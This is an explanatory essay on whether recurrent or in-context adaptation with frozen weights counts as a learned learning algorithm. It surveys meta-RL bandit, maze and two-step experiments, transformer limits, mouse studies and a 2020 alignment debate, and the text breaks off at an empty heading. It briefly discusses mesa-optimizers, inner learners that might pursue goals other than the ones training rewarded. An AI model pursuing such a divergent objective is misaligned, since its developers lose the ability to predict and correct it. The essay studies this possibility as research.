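# When recurrent or in-context adaptation counts as a distinct learned learning algorithm

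## Adapting in weights and adapting in activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers normally keep the weights fixed after training, yet many networks still get better at a task while they work on it. For example, a language model that receives a few words paired with their translations into a made-up code will often translate the next word correctly, even though the code did not appear in its training data. Some researchers think training has produced a second learning algorithm inside the network, while others see a fixed function whose input has grown longer.

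The improvement is possible because, besides its weights, a network has activations, the intermediate values it computes from its current input on the way to an output. Activations change with each new input, while the weights stay fixed after training. If some activations carry over from one step to the next, or if the network can access earlier inputs, what happened earlier can affect its current output.

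The outer learner is the training algorithm that changes the weights. Inner adaptation is any change in behaviour within one input sequence, or within one lifetime of an agent, while the weights stay fixed. The more familiar term "in-context learning" means improvement on a task from examples or experience in a model's input, also with fixed weights. "Inner adaptation" is the more neutral term, because it is disputed whether such changes count as learning.

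### A network that counts coin flips

Inner adaptation is easiest to see in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and passes a bundle of activations, its state, from each step to the next. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write such a network as two functions:

$$y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

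Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step, $y_t$ is the output (such as a prediction or action probabilities), and $w$ denotes the weights. The first function produces the output and the second produces the new state. After training, $w$ stays fixed and only $s$ changes from step to step. With fixed weights and a fixed starting state $s_0$, the two equations define a state machine, a device whose next state and output depend only on its current state and the input. Mikulik and colleagues add that one can view this machine as an adaptive policy or as an online learning algorithm, the two views at issue in the disagreement.

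Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, work through about the smallest case worth having. Someone draws a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, is unknown and could with equal likelihood lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The network sees the flips one by one and has to give the probability that the next one is heads. The best possible answer averages over all values of $p$, giving each value a weight in proportion to how probable it makes the flips so far. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips that average is

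$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}\,dp} = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

A state machine can therefore predict perfectly well, in this sense, by holding two counts. Each head adds one to the first count, each tail adds one to the second, and the output is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). For the flips heads, heads, tails, heads it runs like this:

| Flip just seen | State (heads, tails) | Probability of heads next |
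|---|---|---|
| none yet | (0, 0) | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| heads | (1, 0) | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| heads | (2, 0) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| tails | (2, 1) | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| heads | (3, 1) | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

The order of the flips doesn't affect the prediction. Tails followed by three heads leads to the same state (3, 1) and the same prediction of 0.67. The pair of counts is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the evidence relevant to the prediction.

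A network can learn this counting without being programmed to do it. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with 20 LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. Each sequence came from a newly drawn coin, and the outer learner adjusted the weights to raise the probability the network assigned to the flips that actually came next. When they plotted the trained network's states in two dimensions, the points formed a lattice very like the diagram of the ideal counting machine, and different orderings of the same flips landed in nearly the same place. The match is approximate, and training does not force the network to find the smallest possible machine. Runs with different random starting weights can end in different machines, and nothing guarantees that the counting stays correct on sequences longer than those in training.

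The coin's bias never appears in the input, so the problem is partially observable, meaning that the current input doesn't show everything relevant to the next prediction or action. The video game Pong has the same property when seen one frame at a time. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so a good player needs some memory of earlier frames. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) uses the standard term "belief state" for a compact summary of everything an agent has found out about its surroundings. The two counts are a belief state about the coin, and an estimate of the ball's velocity is also a belief state. People are more willing to speak of learning in the case of the coin, though it isn't obvious why.

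Which summary is sufficient depends on the training tasks. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) studies streams of zeros and ones whose bias jumps at unannounced moments. Two running totals are no longer enough, because a recent run of ones may mean that the old evidence is out of date. The best predictor has to weigh hypotheses about when the last jump happened, and the study tests whether networks with memory learn to predict as well as it does when trained only to predict the next symbol.

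### Rereading the history instead of carrying a state

Most current language models are transformers, not purely recurrent networks. At each step, a transformer uses attention to draw on the earlier inputs again. Instead of passing a state from step to step, it computes each output as one function of all the inputs so far, $y_t = F_w(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. In practice the software stores activations for earlier inputs to avoid recomputing them, but those activations are themselves computed from the history. In the coin example, a transformer needs only the number of flips and the share of heads among them, and attention spread evenly over the past flips computes that share directly.

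After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen and Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, debated whether the difference matters. Gwern held that having access to the history is equivalent to having a recurrent state. A recurrent state is a lossy function of the history, since the state equation can be substituted into itself until only $s_0$ and the inputs remain. So a large enough transformer with access to the full history can compute whatever the state can encode. If the transformer's input is cut down to a single symbol, its inner adaptation disappears, just as it would in a recurrent network whose state was reset to $s_0$ at every step.

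Kosoy replied that this holds for unbounded computers but fails for realistic ones, and gave a game as an example. The game uses a fixed one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits $x$, then player B announces a string $y$ followed by a string $z$. If $y = f(z)$, A's reward is the fraction of bits on which $x$ and $z$ agree; otherwise, A gets the full reward. B's best strategy is to pick $z$ at random, so that A cannot guess it, and announce $f(z)$ before $z$. A recurrent network can keep $z$ in its state while it announces $f(z)$, but a transformer that sees only the record of the game has to recover $z$ from $f(z)$, which is infeasible.

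Kosoy later realized that mixing random bits into the input during the game fixes the problem. The history then contains the bits the network used to generate $z$, so the network can generate $z$ again. The same method lets a transformer simulate any recurrent network that uses randomness. Gwern's equivalence therefore holds, provided the history includes everything that went into the state.

Present-day chatbots show what happens when the condition fails. Mozer and colleagues asked a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to respond to guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" for 60, "lower" for 41 and then "higher" for 70, which no number satisfies. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem for agents whose replies depend only on the public conversation. Suppose the conversation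 so far fits two different secret words, and the next guess calls for a different reply under each. The agent has the same information in both cases, so its reply has the same probabilities in both, and it cannot be reliably right in both even if it chooses at random. The argument requires the secret to vary from game to game. A network that always chose the same word could work it out again at every turn, but then anyone who knew the network would know the word. B's random $z$ was meant to avoid this weakness.

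In their tests Baldelli and colleagues had four open-weight models host Hangman, stopped each game after four turns, and checked whether the model would confirm the word it then revealed and reject other words that fitted equally well. Without private memory the models managed this in 2 to 12% of games. When the models could keep their hidden reasoning from turn to turn, the figure rose to between 82 and 98%, and a short private notepad, rewritten at each turn, gave 76 to 100%. Both remedies are close relatives of Kosoy's, since they put the missing information back where a transformer can reread it. (The notepad is no cure-all. In a second game, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, one of the four models still passed only 18% of the time.)

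Everything in the coin predictor's state came from the flips, and the history contains all of them, so the two designs can compute the same predictions when they adapt to this kind of evidence.

Transformers and recurrent networks do differ in the resources they use and in which tasks are hard for them. In a transformer, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers. Mozer and colleagues point out that if each new state has to be computed from the previous state and the new input, each update must sit higher in the stack than the last, so the layers eventually run out. Some updates avoid this limit because a long chain of them can be collapsed into one function of the whole history. Counting works this way, since additions can happen all at once and in any order. No such shortcut is known for tracking the positions of five cups through a long series of shuffles. *Comparing Transformers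 and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) states that, under standard assumptions, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve general problems of this ordered kind unless the complexity classes $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ are equal. Recurrent networks instead struggle to repeat an arbitrary long passage word for word, because their state has a fixed size.

Developers increasingly combine attention and recurrent layers in one model. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones, and the mixed model reached the same score on a standard knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens (the word fragments that such models read). By their figures, a full attention layer of the older model's dimensions stores 512 mebibytes of activations for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer compresses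 a text of any length into about one mebibyte. A definition of learning that depended on whether the network is recurrent would have to classify these mixed models layer by layer, so recurrence seems a poor criterion.

### Has the coin predictor learned?

There is a good case that adapting in activations counts as learning. Suppose a network predicts the flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Before the first flip, it gives heads a probability of 0.50; after 80 heads in 100 flips, it gives 81/102, or 0.79. The weights contain nothing about this particular coin. The network got that information from the flips, and a different coin would have led to different predictions.

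There is also a good case that the network does not learn from the flips. Once its weights are fixed, so is its prediction for every possible sequence, even before the first flip. There are 2,047 sequences of up to ten flips, counting the empty one, but only 66 possible pairs of heads and tails counts. The ideal counting machine could therefore be replaced by a printed table with 66 rows, which nobody would say learns.

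Both descriptions are true. The predictions improve over the course of a single sequence, and the overall mapping from sequences to predictions never changes. The fixed mapping doesn't settle whether the adaptation counts as a learning algorithm, because the outer learner has a fixed mapping too. If the starting weights, the order of the data and the random seed are fixed, gradient descent is a function from training data to trained weights. The improvement doesn't settle the question either, because a Pong player also does better after looking at the ball, and few people would call that a learning algorithm.

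So the argument has to turn on something narrower. Researchers who say that a network has, or lacks, a learning algorithm of its own tend to rely on one of four tests. The literature has no agreed names for them, and the labels here are home-made:

- improvement with frozen weights: performance rises within one sequence or lifetime although no weight changes;
- a separate update rule: the way the activations take in new evidence differs from the rule by which the outer learner changed the weights;
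- reach beyond the training tasks: the adaptation also works on tasks unlike those the network trained on;
- an objective of its own: the inner process pursues some goal, which could in principle differ from the one that training rewarded.

The coin predictor passes the first test easily. It arguably passes the second, since adding one to a count is an update rule other than gradient descent, though a very minimal one. It does badly on the third, because if the coin's bias jumps halfway through, it keeps averaging the old flips with the new. It fails the fourth, because two counts and a fraction can't represent a goal. Recurrent agents trained by reinforcement learning on many related tasks are stronger candidates, because they have to choose actions as well as predict.

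The answer matters to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, for two reasons. First, training acts on an inner learner only indirectly, through the weights, and an inner learner that is itself an optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer") might pursue something other than what training rewarded. Second, the more a system can learn after its weights are frozen, the less researchers can predict its later behaviour from its behaviour in training.

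## Recurrent agents that keep improving with frozen weights

An agent's choices determine what it finds out, whereas guessing a coin's next flip affects neither the coin nor what the guesser sees next. For example, someone who always orders the same dish never learns whether another one is better.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the usual way to train such agents. The agent tries actions, and the outer learner changes the weights to make the actions that bring numerical rewards more likely. In 2016 one group at DeepMind and another at Berkeley and OpenAI trained recurrent networks in this way on long series of related tasks. They then froze the weights and gave the networks new tasks. The networks tried different actions, found which ones brought rewards and mostly kept to those. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the RL algorithm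 used in training had produced a network whose activations implemented "a second, quite separate RL procedure".

### From correct answers to rewards

The idea that a network can learn with fixed weights is much older. Cotter and Conwell published a conference paper titled *Fixed-weight networks can learn* in 1990. Wang and colleagues took their design from a 2001 paper by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, who trained a recurrent network on a series of curve-fitting tasks, each using a different function from the same family. At every step the network received a value of $x$ and the correct $y$ for the previous step, and had to produce the $y$ that matched the current $x$. Over many tasks it got faster at fitting each new function, and after enough training it could fit new ones with its weights held constant.

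An RL agent has nobody to tell it the correct answer. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the network its own previous action and the reward that followed. Their training objective is

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_w(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $m$ is a task drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the action and reward at step $t$. The history $h_t$ contains the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far on the current task, and the policy $\pi_w$ maps this history to action probabilities. An episode is one stretch of play on one task. The recurrent state resets to its initial value when a new episode begins, so only the weights carry information from one task to the next. This set-up is called meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL).

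Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, independently developed nearly the same design. Their agent gets several attempts at each task, keeps its recurrent state between attempts, and is scored on its total reward across all of them. It can therefore benefit from using the first attempt to explore. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that inner and outer stages of learning can still be separated here in theory, although there is only one network.

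### Bandits

Most of the early experiments used bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which pays out with its own hidden probability. Testing an uncertain arm uses a pull that could have gone to the arm that looks best so far, so to do well the agent has to balance exploring against collecting rewards.

Wang and colleagues trained a network of 48 LSTM units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, drawing both payout probabilities at random between 0 and 1. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by pulling inferior arms:

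$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the better arm's average payout and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$. If the arms pay 75% and 25% of the time, each wrong pull adds 0.5, and random play would cost about 25 over 100 pulls. The outer learner had needed two million pulls to produce a network that could sort out a fresh bandit within 100. The network's regret was lower than that of two well-known hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, though higher than that of the Gittins index, which is close to the best possible. (These curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would look worse.)

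Duan and colleagues give fuller numbers, and they include some very simple rivals. One of them, ε-greedy, pulls the arm with the best record so far, except that now and then it pulls one at random. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm, given the evidence, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 scores each arm by

$$\hat\mu_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}}$$

which is the arm's average so far plus a bonus that is larger for arms with few pulls $T_i$. The table gives the total reward, averaged over 1,000 bandits.

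| Problem | Random | ε-greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 413.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls, the network improves on random play by a third, but ε-greedy does about as well, so a rising score over so short a run can't distinguish sophisticated exploration from crude exploration. With 100 pulls, the network clearly beats ε-greedy. With 500 pulls and 50 arms, it falls well short of the best methods. To check whether the architecture was too limited for this longer problem, Duan and colleagues trained it to copy the Gittins index's choices. It then played as well as the Gittins index, so the shortfall came from the outer learner.

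Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with structure to exploit. In one set of bandits, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so every pull gave information about both arms. When tested on these linked arms, networks trained on them did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. When tested on independent arms, the networks trained on linked arms did worse than those trained on independent arms. Training had evidently built an assumption about the arms into how the networks adapted.

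Another of their bandits tested whether an agent would give up immediate reward for information. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the position of the good arm changed from episode to episode. The eleventh and last arm gave between 0.1 and 1.0, and its reward encoded the good arm's number (0.2 meant arm 2). An episode lasted five pulls. Pulling the eleventh arm first yields only 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for one of the others, but the agent can then collect 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one after another until the good one turns up yields 11 on average. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the good one. Thompson sampling and UCB did not use the information from the eleventh arm.

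In a further experiment the payout probabilities changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and fast in others. A textbook model of such learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, keeps a value estimate $V$ for an option and moves it part of the way towards each new reward:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ should be higher when the environment changes quickly, because old rewards become less informative. Wang and colleagues fitted the learning rule to the frozen network's choices and found higher values of $\alpha$ in the volatile episodes. When they fitted it to an agent that used a fixed $\alpha$, they recovered the fixed value, so the fitting method is less likely to have produced the difference. The fit to the network improved when they allowed for occasional unexplained choices, so the network was probably not running exactly this rule.

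Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, repeated the result on a task from human psychology and found that 37% of the network's units tracked the task's volatility. They note that the fitted learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer learner's, which was 0.00005. The lack of a common unit limits the comparison, because the outer rate scales steps in weights and $\alpha$ scales steps in an estimate of reward. The changes in $\alpha$ within an episode are better evidence that the inner adaptation follows its own rule, since the outer learner was switched off then.

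### Mazes, pictures and a robot hand

Duan and colleagues also built a navigation task in which the agent has to find a target in a small maze, seeing only a first-person view. The maze and the target's position stay the same for two attempts. They trained the agent on 1,000 layouts and tested it on 1,000 others. The agent needed an average of 52.4 steps on its first successful attempt and 39.1 on its second. The second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of the mazes. In larger mazes than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8 steps.

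When the researchers allowed five attempts in the small mazes, the later attempts averaged 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps. The agent improved once, over the two attempts it trained on, and then got slightly worse. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly with their random starting weights. The agent clearly used what it found on its first attempt, but "keeps improving with frozen weights" overstates what it did.

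The same pattern appeared in randomly generated decision problems with ten states and five actions. With ten attempts per problem, the network scored 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. With 100 attempts, it scored 1,913.7, against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suspect that the longer problem is harder for the outer learner. They attribute the network's lead on the shorter one to its tendency to stop exploring early, since ten attempts are too few to map the whole problem.

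Wang and colleagues adapted an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1949 let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After a few rounds with the same pair, Harlow introduced a new one. Practised monkeys guessed on the first round with each new pair and chose correctly after that. In the computer version, the agent chose between two photographs by turning its gaze towards one. The same photograph was rewarded throughout an episode, but the positions changed. When tested with frozen weights on photographs they had never seen, successful agents chose correctly from the second round onward. With the best settings and the better of two architectures, only 43% of training runs reached maximum performance.

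Several controls support the view that the agents in these experiments adapt through their activations. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the bandit network's input, its performance fell to chance. In a navigation task from earlier DeepMind work, a recurrent agent took about 100 steps to find a hidden goal the first time and about 30 to find it again. A network without memory, which saw only the current image, got no faster.

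OpenAI ran a more direct test in 2019 with the recurrent network that controlled its robot hand, which could manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The network had trained in simulation on many variations of the hand, the cube and the physics. In a simulated test, the researchers wiped its recurrent state in the middle of a run, leaving the weights, the hand and the cube unchanged. The network slowed down and then sped up again, much as it had at the start. Changing the physics or disabling a joint also worsened its performance at first, and then it adapted. Wiping the state also destroys short-lived information, such as how the cube is moving at that instant, so the slow first move is only weak evidence that the network had lost an earlier adaptation. The gradual recovery over later moves is harder to explain unless the network was re-estimating the properties of the hand and cube.

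### The two-step task

Wang and colleagues used the two-step task to investigate what kind of procedure the activations carry out, which the evidence above leaves open. Neuroscientists use this task to distinguish two styles of decision-making. A model-free learner records how much reward each action has brought and repeats the successful ones. A model-based learner also has a model of where each action leads, which it uses to work out the consequences before choosing.

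In the task, the agent first picks action $a_1$ or $a_2$. Action $a_1$ leads to state $S_2$ with probability 0.75 and to state $S_3$ with probability 0.25, and these probabilities are reversed for $a_2$. One of the two states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The state with the higher reward rate changes between episodes, but the transition probabilities stay the same throughout training. Behavior after a rare transition helps distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the agent picks $a_2$, lands in $S_2$, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner repeats $a_2$ because that action was rewarded, whereas a model-based learner switches to $a_1$ because it is more likely to lead to $S_2$.

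| What happened last time | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

The frozen network's choices followed the right-hand column. The outer learning algorithm, advantage actor-critic, is model-free, so by the usual standards of neuroscience, model-free training had produced model-based behaviour.

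Wang and colleagues themselves doubted that reading. A model-free system can make the same choices if it represents the situation in a suitable way, and they suspected that their network did this. The agent only needs to track the probability that $S_2$ is the good place, which starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9 after a reward in $S_2$. At that point $a_1$ has a 66% chance of leading to a reward and $a_2$ a 34% chance. But the network doesn't have to calculate these chances while it plays. Because the map never changed in training, the weights can store the rule "if $S_2$ looks good, choose $a_1$; if $S_3$ looks good, choose $a_2$", which would produce choices that look like planning without the agent ever looking ahead.

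Changing the map between episodes would make the test harder, because no stored pairing would fit every map. Wang and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, an explicit planning method. They expected meta-RL on varied but structured tasks to produce something between stored pairings and explicit planning.

### A parallel in the brain

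The 2018 paper used the result as the basis for a theory of the brain. On the standard view, the chemical dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, and this strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. Wang and colleagues proposed that this slow process trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, much as an outer learner trains a recurrent network, and that the cortex's ongoing activity then does the fast learning by itself. With frozen weights, their network reproduced how monkeys divide their choices between two targets in proportion to the rewards each has given. Its units also encoded recent actions, rewards and values, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do.

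Such a resemblance is inconclusive, but the theory also predicts that blocking changes in the connections between neurons should impair the slow learning but not the fast. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, using mice that chose between two spouts whose chances of giving water changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at following the changes. The researchers used light to switch on a molecule that stops connections from strengthening in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. Five mice treated this way throughout 30 sessions learned the skill more slowly than five control mice. In mice that were already experts, the same treatment did not disrupt trial-by-trial learning, but silencing the whole region did.

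This is about as close as anyone gets to freezing the weights in an animal, but the treatment blocked only one way that connections strengthen, in one region, and the rest of the brain could still change. More recently, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from rats learning how food sources run out and refill, and found that prefrontal activity changed systematically as the rats picked up the rule. Both studies support the idea of two timescales of learning, but neither was designed to show whether the fast process involves planning.

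### The dispute of 2020

In 2020 Adam Scholl wrote a widely read post for alignment researchers about Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind and a co-author of both papers by Wang and colleagues. The post presented Botvinick's view that learning algorithms emerge spontaneously when a system with memory is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Many readers thought this was relevant to mesa-optimizers, because if an ordinary RL algorithm produces a second one without being designed to, training might produce inner optimizers quite easily.

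Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought that readers were learning nothing they shouldn't already have known. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In a bandit problem the payout probabilities are hidden. The best policy therefore has to keep track of past rewards and base its choices on them.
2. RL algorithms tend to find policies that are close to the best for the problems they train on.
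3. So anyone who knows these two things should expect a trained network to explore first and then settle on the better arm.
4. An expected result is no reason to change one's mind. In particular, it is almost no evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm.

Shah thinks a bandit player that looks at its past rewards does the same sort of thing as a Pong player that looks at the ball. People call the bandit player's behavior learning because researchers have long studied "learning algorithms" for bandits.

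Duan and colleagues had already made the theoretical part of this argument themselves. They describe the set-up as a single partially observable problem whose hidden part is the identity of the current task, and trace that idea back to control theory from 1960. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) later combined the two descriptions in a single passage, calling the trained network a free-standing RL algorithm and saying that it learns by conditioning on one more data point (the Bayesian account explains what that conditioning means).

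Shah's second step is less secure than the first, and Shah did attach caveats to it. More than half of the Harlow runs missed the ceiling even with the best settings, the maze results depended heavily on the starting weights, and the network fell behind on the longest bandits. We can tell from theory that an optimal policy would adapt, but we need experiments to learn how often RL training gets close to such a policy, and these experiments were informative about that. They still don't reveal much about what happens inside a network that gets close, which was Shah's main concern.

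Shah's disagreement with the original papers was limited. When Scholl asked, Shah agreed that learning was happening in the activations. Shah also thought it reasonable to describe the system both as conditioning on observations and as having given rise to a separate learning algorithm. But Shah rejected the inference from this to internal search.

Nevan Wichers had made a similar point earlier, arguing that an agent could handle a task like Harlow's by usually choosing the picture with the best recent rewards and otherwise choosing at random. Such an agent doesn't consider possible actions and evaluate them against a goal. Wichers's rule is essentially ε-greedy, so Duan and colleagues' table suggests how well it would do. It would nearly match the network over ten pulls, but with 100 pulls and ten arms it scores 77.4 against the network's 83.5. UCB1, a slightly better rule, closes most of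 that gap, scoring 82.4 using only an average, a count and a square root for each arm.

Gwern Branwen replied to Wichers that when the arms are independent, the wins and losses on each arm are sufficient statistics, so even a perfect player needs to remember only those. The coin predictor likewise needs only its two counts. We should therefore expect a simple inner state in an excellent bandit algorithm as well as in a crude one. This answers the objection that a heuristic is too simple to be a learning algorithm. It does not show that the network searches, and if anything it makes search less necessary.

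Scholl defended the original reading on several grounds. Most of the authors were neuroscientists, but nearly all had published in machine learning, so their interest was unlikely to come from ignorance of basic RL. Duan and colleagues, who clearly knew the field, had described their own results in similar terms. The results of the two-step experiment seemed to be evidence of a model-based system that plans ahead. Scholl also found it hard to imagine how an agent could reliably find its way through new mazes without doing something that deserves to be called search.

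The point about the authors' expertise is fair, but it concerns whether the result was interesting, not what the network computes. The two-step evidence is weak for the reason Wang and colleagues gave. The maze argument uses "search" in two senses. An agent can search a maze by walking around it, turning at junctions and remembering dead ends, without comparing possible routes in its activations. Abram Demski, another participant, used the terms "search" and "control" for a related distinction, which matters more for inner alignment than here.

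Scholl's other argument is harder to dismiss. If the prefrontal cortex is a meta-RL system, and if people use it to plan, then the most capable general learner we know of contains a learned learner that searches. That would be some reason to expect the same of future AI systems, whether or not the small networks of 2016 searched. But the argument needs both premises, and the experiments with mice support only the first.

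Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", agreed with Shah that the two 2016 studies were not evidence about the internal structure of the models. Hubinger's paper had called these studies the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, since the closest known case can still be a poor test.

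### Why the adaptation happens in the activations

Hubinger offered timing as an explanation for why training would build a learner inside an agent that already has one outside it. The outer learner can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it and received the reward. If acting well during an episode depends on something the agent has to find out during that episode, the agent itself must find it out and use it.

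Hubinger also put this more formally. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the best policy, and suppose that every efficient procedure that comes close to $\pi^{*}$ has to carry out some operation $f$. Then a network that performs about as well as $\pi^{*}$ must carry out $f$ too. Gradient descent can't carry out $f$ for the network, because it changes the weights for a given situation only after the network has acted in it.

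Another participant objected that the outer learner doesn't have to wait until the end of an episode and could change the weights after every step. Anything worth calling learning leaves a lasting change, which makes a difference at the next step at the earliest, and by then the outer learner could have made the same change. So the timing argument covers only what the network does within one step, which the objector was reluctant to call learning. The objector also expected that a network trained with step-by-step updates would still learn to adapt in its activations, in which case timing can't be the main reason.

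The Harlow experiment offers some support for this. Wang and colleagues trained the agent on 100-step segments of episodes that could last up to 3,600 steps. With their algorithm, this normally means the weights change during an episode, yet the agent still learned to rely on its activations.

The objector proposed instead that gradient steps are a poor way to track what happens in an episode. A recurrent network can add one to a count in its activations whenever an arm gives a reward. To record the same fact in the weights, gradient descent would have to find a small downhill step that changes the relevant estimate by the right amount without disturbing anything else, and ordinary training doesn't arrange the weights to make this easy. Branwen added that the inner procedure can be narrow. The robot-hand network adapts to a new hand far faster than its outer learner could retrain it, but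 it would be no use for a video game. The outer learner can train a network for either task.

When the objector asked for a task that demands learning within a single step, Hubinger suggested predicting text. A model reading a prompt has to work out what the writer is trying to do before it can predict the next word. The objector accepted that this was learning in the everyday sense, but doubted that it required anything like an inner RL algorithm.

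A weaker form of Hubinger's argument withstands the objection. If the weights stay fixed during an episode, as they do in all the tests with frozen weights, any improvement within the episode has to come from the activations. The argument does not identify the operation $f$. In the coin task $f$ is counting, and in the bandit task it may be little more than that. The objector also noted that one has to rule out networks that merely store the right response to every history, since such a network would perform well without carrying out $f$.

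### What improvement can establish

If an agent with frozen weights does better late in an episode than early, and loses this advantage in controls that remove access to its rewards or its past state, this is good evidence that information about the current task has entered its activations and changed its behavior. An agent without memory fails this test, as does one that improved only because training was still going on.

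The test doesn't distinguish a learning algorithm from conditioning on the history, because any good policy for a task with hidden information will pass. A steeper improvement doesn't indicate a more sophisticated process either. The steepest came in the eleven-armed bandit, where the reward rose from an average of 0.55 on the first pull to 5 on every later one. Eleven fixed rules would do equally well. The first is to pull arm 11, and each of the other ten pairs a payout with the arm to pull from then on. The outer learner may have determined in advance all the exploring that the agent appears to do in that task.

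An experimenter can learn more from an agent's mistakes on tasks that don't match its training than from its improvement on tasks that do. The networks trained on linked arms did worse when the arms were independent, presumably because they kept treating a win on one arm as evidence against the other. That assumption is part of the rule by which the activations take in evidence, and an improvement curve on linked arms would not have revealed it.

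## How learning in activations differs from learning in weights

If learning in activations follows its own rule, experiments should be able to show how that rule differs from the outer learner's. Psychologists test for such differences with a standard method called dissociation. Two processes count as distinct if an experimenter can block or change each without affecting the other, or if one manipulation helps one process and harms the other. Impairing only one of them is not enough. If a treatment impairs memory for faces but not for words, there could still be a single memory process, with faces simply being harder to remember. A second treatment that impairs memory for words but not for faces would rule out that explanation.

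An artificial network still adapts to its input when its weights are frozen, and it keeps whatever its weights store when the input is deleted. It therefore holds information in two places, but it may use the same learning rule for both. A program that saves the same running average in two files also holds information in two places, using only one rule. A more informative test gives learning in activations and learning in weights the same evidence and compares the results.

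### Blocking plasticity in mice

Researchers can't simply freeze the weights in a brain, so the blocking experiment is worth doing in animals. As described earlier, Hattori and colleagues found that stopping connections in the orbitofrontal cortex from growing stronger slowed the mice's learning across sessions but not the trial-by-trial learning of experts. The treatment leaves earlier strengthening intact, so it should not erase what a mouse has already learned. The treated mice did about as well as the controls for the first five days, but from the sixth day on they chose the better spout less often and relied less on recent rewards.

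The five expert mice got the treatment in every other session, and it had no detectable effect on how they adjusted their choices to recent rewards. In other mice, the researchers silenced the whole region on only about 13% of trials. On those trials, past rewards largely stopped influencing the mice's choices, and the mice fell back on a habitual preference for one side.

This dissociation is shown in only one direction, because the experiment did not test whether slow learning can continue while fast learning is blocked. Slow learning may be impossible in that case, since it works by improving the fast process. With five mice, a small effect could also have gone undetected. The influence of past rewards largely returned on the trials after a silenced one, which suggests that some record of those rewards survived, perhaps in another region.

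### One network with opposite preferences

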